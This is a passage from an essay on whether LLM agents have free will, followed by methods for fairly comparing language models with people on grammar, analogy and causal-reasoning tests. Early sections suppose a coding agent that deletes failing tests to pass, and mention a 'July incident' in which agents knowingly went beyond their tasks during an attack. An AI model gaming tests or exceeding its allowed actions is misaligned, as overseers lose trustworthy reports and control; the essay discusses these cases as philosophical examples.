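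Keshet (2026) rightly argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that sampling makes a model's outputs vary without making the model their author. If the random draw is the only difference between deleting the test and repairing it, the result is luck, and raising the temperature gives the model no more control over it. Libertarian accounts of free will face the same problem with people. If a random event in your brain had settled whether you drank coffee or tea, you would have had less control over the choice.

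But randomness doesn't show that a model lacks control either. Suppose the user mentions that the failing test protects hospital patients from overdoses, and the probability of "delete" falls from 70 to 1 per cent. The random draw didn't cause that fall. Any control the model has must lie in how the probabilities depend on its situation and its goals.

Randomness can also be useful to a system that has control. The psychologist William James thought that free choice has two stages. Possibilities first come to mind spontaneously, and then we select among them rationally. Some AI systems generate several solutions at random and keep the best. Keshet objects that these systems select by likelihood, consistency or someone else's scoring rule, without evaluating reasons *as* reasons. This objection is stronger against a system that picks the answer that came up most often than against an agent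 that tries each repair and keeps the one that works.

### An agent in Minecraft

In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Martela (2025) uses the same three conditions as List and claims that some LLM agents already have "functional free will". ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* explains that this kind of free will leaves aside whether anyone is "truly free".

Martela uses two cases. One is Voyager, an agent that explores the video game Minecraft. It sets itself tasks, such as making a pickaxe, writes programs to carry them out, and saves the programs that work. The other is Spitenik, a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of today's drones. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela thinks that to understand and predict such agents, we have to assume they have free will, and that the cases apply broadly to current LLM agents.

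Voyager fits List's account of free will reasonably well. It's hard to explain why it collects wood before stone without mentioning its plan to make a pickaxe, or to explain that plan without mentioning the alternatives. Spitenik is weaker evidence because it is a fictional drone, which can illustrate what would count as free will but can't show that any real system has it. Concluding that LLM agents in general have free will would also require showing that their beliefs and goals stay stable when the wording changes, and neither case shows this.

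Critics also object to calling this free will. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that List's three conditions describe only "functional autonomy", the ability to pursue fixed ends flexibly without supervision. It argues that strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values, and that this ability depends on consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride. Voyager would not meet this requirement because, although it chooses its own tasks, its designers gave it the overall aim of discovering as many different things as possible.

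One argument that free will requires consciousness is that people attribute free will to robots only when they presume the robots are conscious. This is evidence about how people use the term "free will", but it doesn't show that a system without feelings couldn't revise its goals.

### The addict who would rather not

Voyager's aim would matter less if Voyager could reflect on it. In 1971 Frankfurt proposed that free will depends on our attitudes towards our own desires. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, your will as the desire that actually leads you to act, and a second-order volition as a wish for a particular desire to be your will.

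An unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants not to be moved by that desire. When he takes the drug anyway, his will isn't free, because it isn't the will he wants. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who has no second-order volitions. A wanton may reason well about how to get what he wants, but he doesn't care which of his desires moves him to act, so he doesn't have free will either.

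A chatbot may write that it wishes it flattered people less, but it could have learned to say that from its training text, so its behaviour over time would be better evidence. Suppose the coding agent finds from its records that it tends to delete failing tests, writes itself a rule against doing so, and follows the rule even when deleting a test would raise its score. An interpretationist might call that a second-order volition. A representationalist would look for an internal state that plays this role, and anyone who accepts Butlin's conditions would first ask whether the agent has desires at all. Without stronger evidence, the safest conclusion on Frankfurt's account is that an LLM agent may be intelligent but still a wanton, meaning that it has no second-order volitions.

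### Would a good reason stop it?

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave a different account in 1998, based on responsiveness to reasons. An ordinary thief won't steal a watch while a police officer is looking at him, because the process that leads him to act responds to reasons. Someone with a strong enough compulsion will steal it anyway. Fischer and Ravizza require the process to recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, including some moral ones, and to be capable of acting on them. The process must also be the agent's own, which means roughly that he sees himself as the source of his actions and as a fair target for praise or blame.

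Keshet says LLMs fail even this compatibilist standard because statistical correlations govern their behaviour. But this looks like the redescription fallacy again, since Fischer and Ravizza ask how a system's behaviour would change if its reasons were different. One way to check is to return to the example of the failing test. The agent should be less willing to delete the test after learning that it protects patients, but a change in the font or the user's greeting should not make it less willing.

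In the July incident, the agent that refused to take part seems to have responded to a moral reason, while others knew they were going beyond their tasks and carried on. Fischer and Ravizza's account allows for this mix, because people also ignore reasons they recognise. So current agents may respond to reasons to some extent, though how far is an empirical question.

Keshet's argument about ownership is stronger. He points out that a model may say that promises ought to be kept and later justify breaking one, without treating either statement as binding on itself. People are inconsistent too, but we can hold them to what they said last week. An agent with lasting memory might come to treat its earlier commitments as binding, but nobody has shown that current agents reliably do. Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, is more generous than Keshet, concluding that free will is a spectrum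 and that systems capable of reasoning about themselves can have some degree of it.

### Goals that someone else chose

A developer could train a model to respond to reasons, and even to approve of its own goals. Derk Pereboom's manipulation argument is meant to show that this wouldn't be enough for free will. He describes four versions of a story in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. In each, Plum endorses the desire that moves him and would have acted differently if his reasons had been different enough.

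1. Neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment by pressing buttons.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly, and have left him alone since.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason selfishly when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world.

Pereboom thinks the Plum whom neuroscientists control with buttons is clearly not responsible for the murder. He also thinks that no step from one version to the next changes whether Plum is responsible, so the ordinary Plum isn't responsible either. If this is right, meeting Frankfurt's or Fischer and Ravizza's conditions isn't enough to make anyone in a deterministic world responsible. An AI system looks a lot like the Plum whom neuroscientists programmed and then left alone.

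In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä apply a related argument to machines. They note that when a critic names a capacity that robots lack, engineers promise to build it into the next generation. So they imagine a robot that already has every such capacity, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values, and argue that its history as a product of engineering could still undermine its autonomy.

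They rely on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day because she has come to care about her work more than anything else. Her colleague Beth has other interests until brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. The two women's minds now work alike, but only Ann is autonomous. If Ann and Beth differ in autonomy because of their histories, a person and a robot could too.

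Beth is an imperfect comparison, because the brainwashers replaced values she already had. A new robot, like a baby, has no earlier values to lose. The example shows that overwriting someone's character is wrong, but not that a character other people gave you can never be your own.

*The Pragmatist Approach* holds that a goal coded by a developer can't be the system's own, however cleverly the system pursues it. Compatibilists can reply that people don't choose their genes or upbringing either, and that parents often try hard to give their children particular values. If a goal is yours only when nobody else put it there, few people have any goals of their own. Yuan, in *The Nature Of Free Will In The Age Of AI*, accepts that our choices come from our brains, histories and values, and asks, "Where else would they come from?" List argues that if free will required control over everything that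 shaped us, no court could hold anyone responsible for anything.

Pereboom concludes that we are in the same position as the programmed Plum. A compatibilist can reverse his argument and say that the ordinary Plum is as responsible as any other murderer, so if no step makes a difference, the programmed Plum is responsible too. Which argument you accept depends on whether you are more certain that the ordinary murderer is responsible or that the programmed one is not. Another reply is that one step does make a difference, because Plum reasons for himself once the neuroscientists have left. While they are pressing the buttons, they do his reasoning for him, like the marionette's puppeteer.

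This second reply matters for AI because developers have much less control over their systems than Pereboom's neuroscientists have over Plum. OpenAI trained the July agents but neither planned nor wanted the attack, so it is harder to say that the agents merely carried out a designer's choice. Still, behavior that results from an accident of training isn't freely chosen either.

Compatibilists may also care about what an agent can do with the goals it starts with. Hakli and Mäkelä describe a soldier's son who absorbs his father's values and becomes a mercenary, then grows uneasy about the killing, questions what he is fighting for and becomes a peace activist. He could revise the values he was raised with, even though he didn't choose his upbringing. LLM agents constantly revise their plans, but it is much less clear whether they can revise their final goals for reasons of their own. A system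 with fixed weights may have little room to do so except through the notes it keeps.

### Reasons that come from being alive

The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, whose 2023 account Yuan summarises, looks for the source of our reasons in biology. Like the enactivists, he uses the example of a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The bacterium combines signals from outside with information about its own state, such as how hungry it is, and what the signals mean to it depends on its structure and its ancestors' history. As nervous systems became more complex, animals could represent their surroundings more abstractly and imagine the consequences of an action. Humans can also ask what kind of people they want to be. On this view, free will is a special kind of causation, in which the organism itself is the cause that matters.

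If only living things can have reasons of their own, current AI systems have no free will, however well they plan. Anyone who holds this view, like anyone who holds the enactive view of agency, has to explain why a history of survival can give a system its own reasons when a history of training can't. Abilities such as simulating consequences and questioning one's own aims don't obviously require metabolism, so someone could accept much of Mitchell's account of what free will does for us and still think a machine might acquire it.

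### Free, but not to blame

A person can act of his own free will and still not be to blame for the result. A host whose soup makes his guests ill, for example, may not be to blame if he couldn't have known that the mushrooms were poisonous. List adds that blame requires an understanding of right and wrong. He thinks some animals have free will but aren't morally responsible, because they can't think in moral terms. Martela also considers free will necessary but not sufficient for responsibility.

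Others connect free will and moral responsibility more closely. Lumen Learning's *Freedom of the Will* notes that most philosophers now use "free will" to mean the control a person needs to deserve praise or blame. Keshet uses the term in roughly this way, so he and Martela partly mean different things by it. In Chalmers's subscript notation, Martela claims that some LLM agents have free will₁, the capacity to choose and control one's actions, while Keshet denies that LLMs have free will₂, the authorship that responsibility requires. They still disagree about whether LLMs have beliefs and goals of their own, which free will₁ also requires.

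*The Pragmatist Approach* warns that developers could use List's definition to escape blame by saying that the system made the decision. They could try, but the definition doesn't support that excuse. List says explicitly that free will isn't enough for responsibility. Even if a system were fully responsible, its developer could still be at fault, just as a company that knowingly hires a reckless driver can be at fault for a crash even though the driver chose to speed.

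We can also stop an agent without first settling whether it deserves blame. Pereboom, who thinks nobody deserves blame in the usual sense, compares locking up a dangerous criminal to quarantining someone with an infectious disease. We may confine the patient to protect other people, although he did nothing wrong by falling ill. The same reasoning would allow a developer to shut down or retrain a dangerous agent, whether or not it could have done otherwise.

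## Comparing machines and humans fairly

The tendency of language models to excuse broken promises, which Keshet complains about, distinguishes them from people only if models do this more often, or in cases where people wouldn't. Finding out requires giving both the same test, which is difficult because a test with the same wording can still make very different demands on a person and a program.

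A test score can also understate or overstate ability, as when one student freezes in an exam and another copies. As van Duijn and colleagues report, Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should distinguish between competence and performance in this way. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, think researchers usually make this distinction only when a language model does well. Researchers then ask whether it really has the ability, but they seldom ask what might have interfered when it does badly.

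Millière and Rathkopf suspect that this comes from a reasonable wish to stop people from seeing a human mind in every fluent reply. But overcorrecting for that tendency is also a bias, and they describe two forms of it.

### What can get in the way

"Auxiliary oversight" is the assumption that a model lacks an ability if it fails a test of that ability. The model may instead have failed because of an auxiliary factor, something else that performance on the test depends on. Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that affect language models.

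A task can require abilities other than the one it is meant to test. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, illustrate this with arithmetic. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but it still tests arithmetic. Word problems also require reading, so a child who adds well may fail them because she reads poorly.

A model may also fail because it can't do enough computation before answering. Theorists have shown that transformers can't solve many step-by-step problems if they have to answer at once. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model in 2025 that can repeat its internal processing as often as researchers allow, without writing out intermediate steps. One test sentence was about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because something was too big. With the same weights and the same sentence,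 the model's top answer for what was too big was the jars after a few repetitions, but changed to the correct answer, the glow sticks, after more.

Finally, one process inside a network can interfere with another. The network that learned clock arithmetic kept making mistakes on new sums for a while after it had found the general method, because the answers it had memorised earlier still affected its output. Its score improved when further training removed those memorised answers.

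Anyone with enough imagination could blame any failure on auxiliary factors, so Millière and Rathkopf require that a factor actually lower the score and be conceptually separate from the ability being tested. Removing the factor is a good check only if doing so doesn't give away the answer, as a tutor would by whispering it to a nervous student.

### A method that isn't ours

The other bias, which Millière and Rathkopf call "mechanistic chauvinism", is the assumption that if a model does as well as people but by a different method, its method can't be general.

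Suppose a network adds numbers by a procedure that no schoolchild uses. If the procedure works for numbers outside its training data, the network can add, unlike a machine that only looks up sums in a table. We should judge the network by how widely its procedure works, which we can test with new sums without asking whether the procedure resembles ours.

One objection is that human thinking is the right standard, because humans are the only creatures that indisputably think in language and models learned from human text. Millière and Rathkopf reply, as Boyle does, that human abilities are only a starting point. They add that researchers who study how models work may discover abilities with no close human equivalent.

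Mechanistic chauvinism differs from what Buckner calls anthropofabulation, which involves exaggerating how well people do. A researcher who never tests people and assumes they would all score 100 per cent makes Buckner's mistake, even if she doesn't care what method the model uses. These mistakes are easier to see in actual disputes. The three disputes below concern models that are now several generations old, so their scores are out of date, but researchers can still make the same mistakes with new models.

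### Who got the practice?

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are rusty," one clause sits inside another, so a reader has to match "holds" with "man" and then "are" with "keys". Many linguists in Chomsky's tradition regard the ability to nest clauses like this as a hallmark of human language.

In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues reported that models such as GPT-2-XL chose the right verb almost every time in short nested sentences. When they added a three-word phrase such as "near the cabinet", the models did worse than chance. People had done better, and the researchers concluded that this kind of model is fundamentally limited in how it handles nesting.

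Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, points out that the people had received instructions, examples and feedback on their answers, while the models had received no preparation. In 2023, Andrew Lampinen tried to correct this by testing the language model Chinchilla on the same task with several example sentences before each question. Chinchilla then did better than people even on the hardest sentences. Lampinen also reanalysed the human results and found that people seemed to do little better than chance the first few times they met a difficult structure, even after their training.

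Lampinen changed the model as well as the conditions, so the examples may not explain the whole improvement. But a larger model alone doesn't seem to have been enough. GPT-3 is also much larger than GPT-2-XL, and without examples it did no better than chance on the hard sentences.

The first study's comparison mostly measured the difference between people who had practice and models that had none. Examples could have taught Chinchilla the answers if, for instance, the right verb in them had always been plural. But a few sentences can't teach a system English grammar from nothing, and the people had examples too, so the same objection would apply to their results.

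### Asking the model, or reading its probabilities

Hu and Frank used two methods to test whether models are sensitive to grammar. In one, they gave a model two sentences that differed in one detail, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and asked which was more grammatical. The model had to respond with 1 or 2. In the other, they asked no question. They calculated the probability that the model assigned to each sentence and checked whether the grammatical one was more probable.

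Models scored lower when asked about grammaticality. To answer, a model has to be sensitive to the grammar, know what "grammatical" means, and connect its preference to a number. Similarly, babies of six to nine months look towards an object when they hear its name, long before they can say the name.

Hu and Frank expected the extra demands to hurt weaker models most, as they do younger children. The gap between the two methods was indeed largest in models that were smaller or had less training. If a small model had simply lacked the ability, it should have done equally badly by either method. Hu and Frank found the same pattern in reasoning problems. In one, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model has to find the price of the coat. The right answer is $1.50, but the tempting one is $3. Models did better when the researchers compared the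 probabilities of those two answers than when the models had to write an answer.

The choice of method had already caused a dispute about grammar. In 2023 Dentella and colleagues asked three versions of GPT-3 whether sentences were grammatically correct. The models were often wrong, tended to answer yes, and often changed their answers when asked again. Another group, including Jennifer Hu, then arranged the same materials in pairs and compared the probabilities the models gave to the sentences in each pair. The models were nearly perfect on most kinds of sentence. The exception was sentences with deeply nested clauses, on which people also did little better than chance.

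Dentella and her colleagues object that this comparison is unfair because nobody can read such probabilities from a person's brain. They also think that a sentence is either grammatical or not, so preferring one sentence to another isn't the same as judging it correct. Millière replies that the preference still shows whether the model is sensitive to a particular rule, and that the strength of that preference predicts people's judgements.

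Both methods can be right, depending on the claim. A model's probabilities are better evidence of whether it has learned the rule about plurals, and its bad answers don't prove that it never did. But a publisher that wants a model to tell authors which sentences are wrong needs it to answer the question correctly.

### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", what should "i j k l" become? Most people say "i j k m", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of the analogy problems tested.

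Critics suspected that GPT-3's training text contained similar puzzles. Damian Hodel and Jevin West, in *Response* (2023), therefore used an invented alphabet and sometimes required a move of two places instead of one. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell also scrambled the alphabet. One of their alphabets begins x y l k w b f z t n j. Changing "x y l k" to "x y l w" replaces the last letter with the next one in this alphabet, so "b f z t" should become "b f z n". The models did much worse than on the ordinary alphabet, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy.

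In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the new puzzles also require the solver to count positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models were known to do badly. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it used code to find each letter's position in the alphabet, and it did about as well as people. Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse than people. Its wrong answers, like people's, often followed a simpler rule that also fitted the example.

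This looks like a clear case of an auxiliary factor, but the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than their access to code. The researchers told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code could write out its reasoning and usually did. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from writing out the reasoning. That would still be an auxiliary factor, but counting would not have been the only problem.

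The counting explanation has another difficulty. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models (2024)* describes a check in which models saw a scrambled alphabet and one of its letters, and had to give the next letter. They were usually right, so they mostly understood what "next" meant in the new alphabet, and a puzzle like the one above needs only one such step. A defender of GPT-4 can reply that finding the next letter is easier as a separate question than as part of a larger problem. People can also look back at the printed alphabet as often as they like.

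A better experiment would test one model on the same puzzles with and without code, and with and without room to write out its reasoning, in all four combinations. If code helped even when the model could reason in writing, the counting explanation would be much stronger. Without that comparison, the evidence suggests that GPT-4 could solve such analogies under good conditions, but it doesn't show exactly why it had failed before.

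*Response* also uses human scores in an unusual way, to check that the new puzzles make sense and that people can solve them rather than as a standard GPT-3 has to reach. A model could do worse than people and still reason by analogy, or do better without using analogy.

### Toast, steam and a smoke alarm

A version of this problem arises in causal reasoning, because people's judgments can differ from those that follow from the rules of probability. Suppose a smoke alarm goes off, and you know that either burnt toast or shower steam can trigger it. You suspect the toast, but then you hear that someone has just had a long, hot shower. You should now suspect the toast less, because the steam may be enough to explain the alarm. This is called "explaining away".

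We can calculate how far your suspicion should fall. Say that there is a 0.5 chance that someone burnt toast this morning and, independently, a 0.5 chance that someone had a hot shower. Each sets off the alarm with a probability of 0.8, and there is a background probability of 0.1 that something else does. The alarm stays silent only if everything that could set it off fails to:

P(alarm | toast, no shower) = 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82

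P(alarm | toast and shower) = 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.964

With neither toast nor shower, the probability of an alarm is the background rate of 0.1. The probability of burnt toast was 0.5 before the alarm. If the alarm goes off and you know that nobody showered, it rises to 0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.1), or about 0.89. If you know that somebody did shower, it is 0.964 ÷ (0.964 + 0.82), or about 0.54, which is 0.35 lower and almost what it was before the alarm.

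Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 language models with 48 students on problems of this form. The students' answers came from an experiment published in 2017, which used stories about economics, sociology and the weather because the students were unlikely to know much about these subjects. In one story, living in cities and a lack of interest in religion each help people to move up in society. The students made 11 judgements on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how likely the effect was when only one cause was present, or how likely one cause was when the effect and the other cause were both present.

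Both the students and the models judged the effect more likely when more of its causes were present. The students showed less explaining away than most of the models. Their belief in one cause was only about 0.1 lower when the other cause was present than when it was absent. Dettki (2025), in *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, had earlier found explaining away in 27 of 30 models, 24 of which showed more of it than the students.

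The students also made a mistake that most of the models avoided. When the students knew nothing about the effect, they judged one cause more likely if the other was present. In the alarm example, this would mean hearing the shower and concluding that someone was more likely to be burning toast, before any alarm had gone off.

*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) tested four older models, with mixed results. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more than the students did, but GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro treated the presence of one cause as evidence for the other. In the 2026 study, irrelevant sentences weakened explaining away in many models, and asking the models to reason step by step largely restored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was hardly affected by irrelevant sentences or by meaningless variable names. There are no human answers for these altered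 problems, so we can't say whether the students would have been affected more or less than the models.

### What the students may have been thinking

These results don't show that the models reason about causes better than people do. The stories left out how strong the causes were, how common they were, and whether anything else could produce the effect. There was no single right answer, because the size of the drop depends on what the person answering assumes about these things.

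Suppose you think that smoke alarms often go off because of dust or a low battery. We can represent this by raising the background probability from 0.1 to 0.5 and leaving the other numbers alone:

| Background probability | Belief in burnt toast if nobody showered | Belief in burnt toast if somebody showered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.12 |

Someone who follows the rules of probability perfectly can therefore show a drop close to the students'. The students do seem to have allowed more for causes the stories left out. When Dettki and colleagues fitted a formula like the one above to everyone's answers, most of the models appeared to rely more on the stated causes and less on a background probability than the students did.

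This doesn't justify all of the students' answers. A high background probability gives them no reason to think one cause makes the other more likely. The problems presented the causes as independent, though the students might have suspected a hidden factor behind both, as when a flat full of guests means more toast and more showers. Earlier research has also found that people often explain away less than they should.

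The conditions also differed in ways that could help or hinder the students. The students studied the material first and could see a diagram of the causes while they answered, whereas the models got everything in one block of text. But the students answered with a slider that started at 50, while the models gave a number. Dettki and colleagues suggest that the slider may have encouraged answers near the middle of the scale. If so, it would have made the students' explaining away look weaker than it was.

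Dettki notes that the instructions didn't tell the models whether to consider unmentioned causes. The students and the models may therefore have in effect answered different questions. Someone taking an exam would probably assume that only the stated causes matter. A model that reasons this way could mislead a doctor, who shouldn't assume that the two diseases on her list are the only possible causes of her patient's fever.

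### The right answer or the human answer?

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes human-level from human-like performance. A system is human-level if it gets as many answers right as people do. It is human-like if it also makes similar mistakes, is unsure about similar things, and varies in its answers roughly as people do.

On the problems with two causes, many models followed the rules of probability more closely than the students did, which made them less human-like. Whether this is good depends on what we want the model for. A model that avoids the students' mistakes is better for helping with a diagnosis, but a researcher who wants to predict how a jury will react to evidence should prefer a model that makes the same mistakes as people.

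Ying and colleagues recommend using people as the standard for questions that have no independent right answer, such as whether a joke is in bad taste. Many tests of such judgements still have an official answer to each question. The researchers took 30 questions from each of nine well-known tests and gave them to 117 people, whose responses agreed with the official answers only 69.7 per cent of the time on average. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, the figure was 45 per cent, which is worse than guessing. One remark, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art," was officially "unsupportive", but people rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average.

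Some of the disagreement may arise because people answered with sliders, whereas the original tests offered fixed choices. Even so, a model that scored 95 per cent on such a test would be better than people at agreeing with whoever wrote the answers, not at recognising support. Anthropofabulation can also enter a study unnoticed in this way, because a list of official answers looks like a record of what people would say.

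Disagreement among people can be informative too. If half of them are sure a remark is ironic and half are sure it isn't, the average answer is "perhaps", which nobody gave. Ying and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare the whole spread of human answers with the spread of a model's answers.

### When success should not count

Researchers can also overrate a model by interpreting its success as they would a person's, so none of this means that they should be more generous to models.

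The best-known danger is that the test was in the model's training data, as the story of Sally's marble probably was. Ying and colleagues add that the training data may also have included the expected answers, which a child taking the test has not seen.

Even a model that hasn't seen the exact question before can benefit from knowing what people usually write. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 had to decode messages written in a simple code. It succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. The code was equally easy in both cases, so GPT-4 must have got some of its answers partly by favouring plausible sentences. People do this too, which is why we overlook misprints in familiar phrases, but a gap this large suggests that GPT-4's grasp of the code was weak. Newer reasoning models do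 much better on such tasks, though they still do better when the sentence is likely.

A shortcut can work so well that ordinary tests never reveal it. Models trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan learned to predict the next turn almost perfectly, but their performance collapsed when researchers introduced legal but unusual detours. The street map implied by their predictions included many streets that don't exist. A human driver who had never made a wrong turn would almost certainly know the city better.

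Linguists check whether a model relies on a shortcut by writing sentences in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as ones where the nearest noun isn't the verb's subject. Millière describes a 2018 study in which Gulordava and colleagues also replaced the main words with random ones, leaving grammatical nonsense. The networks lost only a little accuracy, which is good evidence that they weren't just using which words usually go together. In another study, a pronoun such as "himself" had to match the right noun. GPT-2 did no better than chance when another noun came between them, because it relied on whichever noun was closest.

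Fluent wording is harder to guard against, because in people it usually goes with ability. If someone correctly explains that an ABAB rhyme scheme means the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, we expect her to recognise one. Van Duijn and colleagues report that models have given such definitions correctly and then failed to apply them, making mistakes that no person who could give the definition would make. So a good explanation is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. Researchers can correct for this by asking both people and models to use a concept as well as define it.

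### How to run a fair comparison

Suppose researchers wanted to repeat the comparison between students and models with new problems about alarms, toast and showers. They could do it in these steps:

1. **Write down the claim first.** "Models follow the rules of probability better than people" and "models reason about causes as people do" are different claims, and the same result can support one and count against the other.
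2. **Choose a standard that fits the claim.** To compare answers with the rules of probability, tell everyone how common and how strong the causes are, and whether anything else can set off the alarm. To compare models with people, collect answers from a wider group than students at one university, and keep the whole spread of answers.
3. **Write new problems and keep them private until the test is over.** Use invented devices as well as familiar ones, so that neither side can rely on what it already knows about smoke alarms.
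4. **Work out how a shortcut would score.** Someone who always doubted one cause on hearing about another would seem to be explaining away. So include causes that work only together, such as a gas leak and a spark. After an explosion, learning that there was a spark gives you no reason to doubt the gas leak.
5. **Test the other skills separately.** Check that people and models can use the scale and remember what causes what. Someone who fails these checks may fail the main problems for the same reason.
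6. **Match the help.** Give both sides equivalent instructions, examples, feedback and room for working. The help doesn't have to take the same form, just as a blind student needs the exam in Braille. If the students see a diagram, a model that can't process images should get a description of it. Let everyone type a number instead of using a slider.
7. **Decide what is being tested.** A model on its own and an agent that can run code may get different scores. If the agent can use code to do the arithmetic, the people should have a calculator.
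8. **Change one thing at a time, for both sides.** Reword the problem, reverse the order of the causes or add irrelevant sentences, and see whose answers change. Without human results for the altered problems, a change in a model's answers can't show that it is more fragile than a person.
9. **Investigate successes and failures equally.** If the models get a second attempt with an obstacle removed, the people should get one too. Report the attempts that made no difference along with those that helped.
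10. **Look inside the model where possible.** See whether some internal state tracks how likely the burnt toast is, and whether changing that state changes the answer. This can show whether a failure came from the causal reasoning or from a later step, such as turning a belief into a number.
11. **Limit the conclusion to what was tested.** Name the version of the model, its settings and the date. A good result on problems with two stated causes wouldn't show that the model could work out for itself why an alarm keeps going off at three in the morning.
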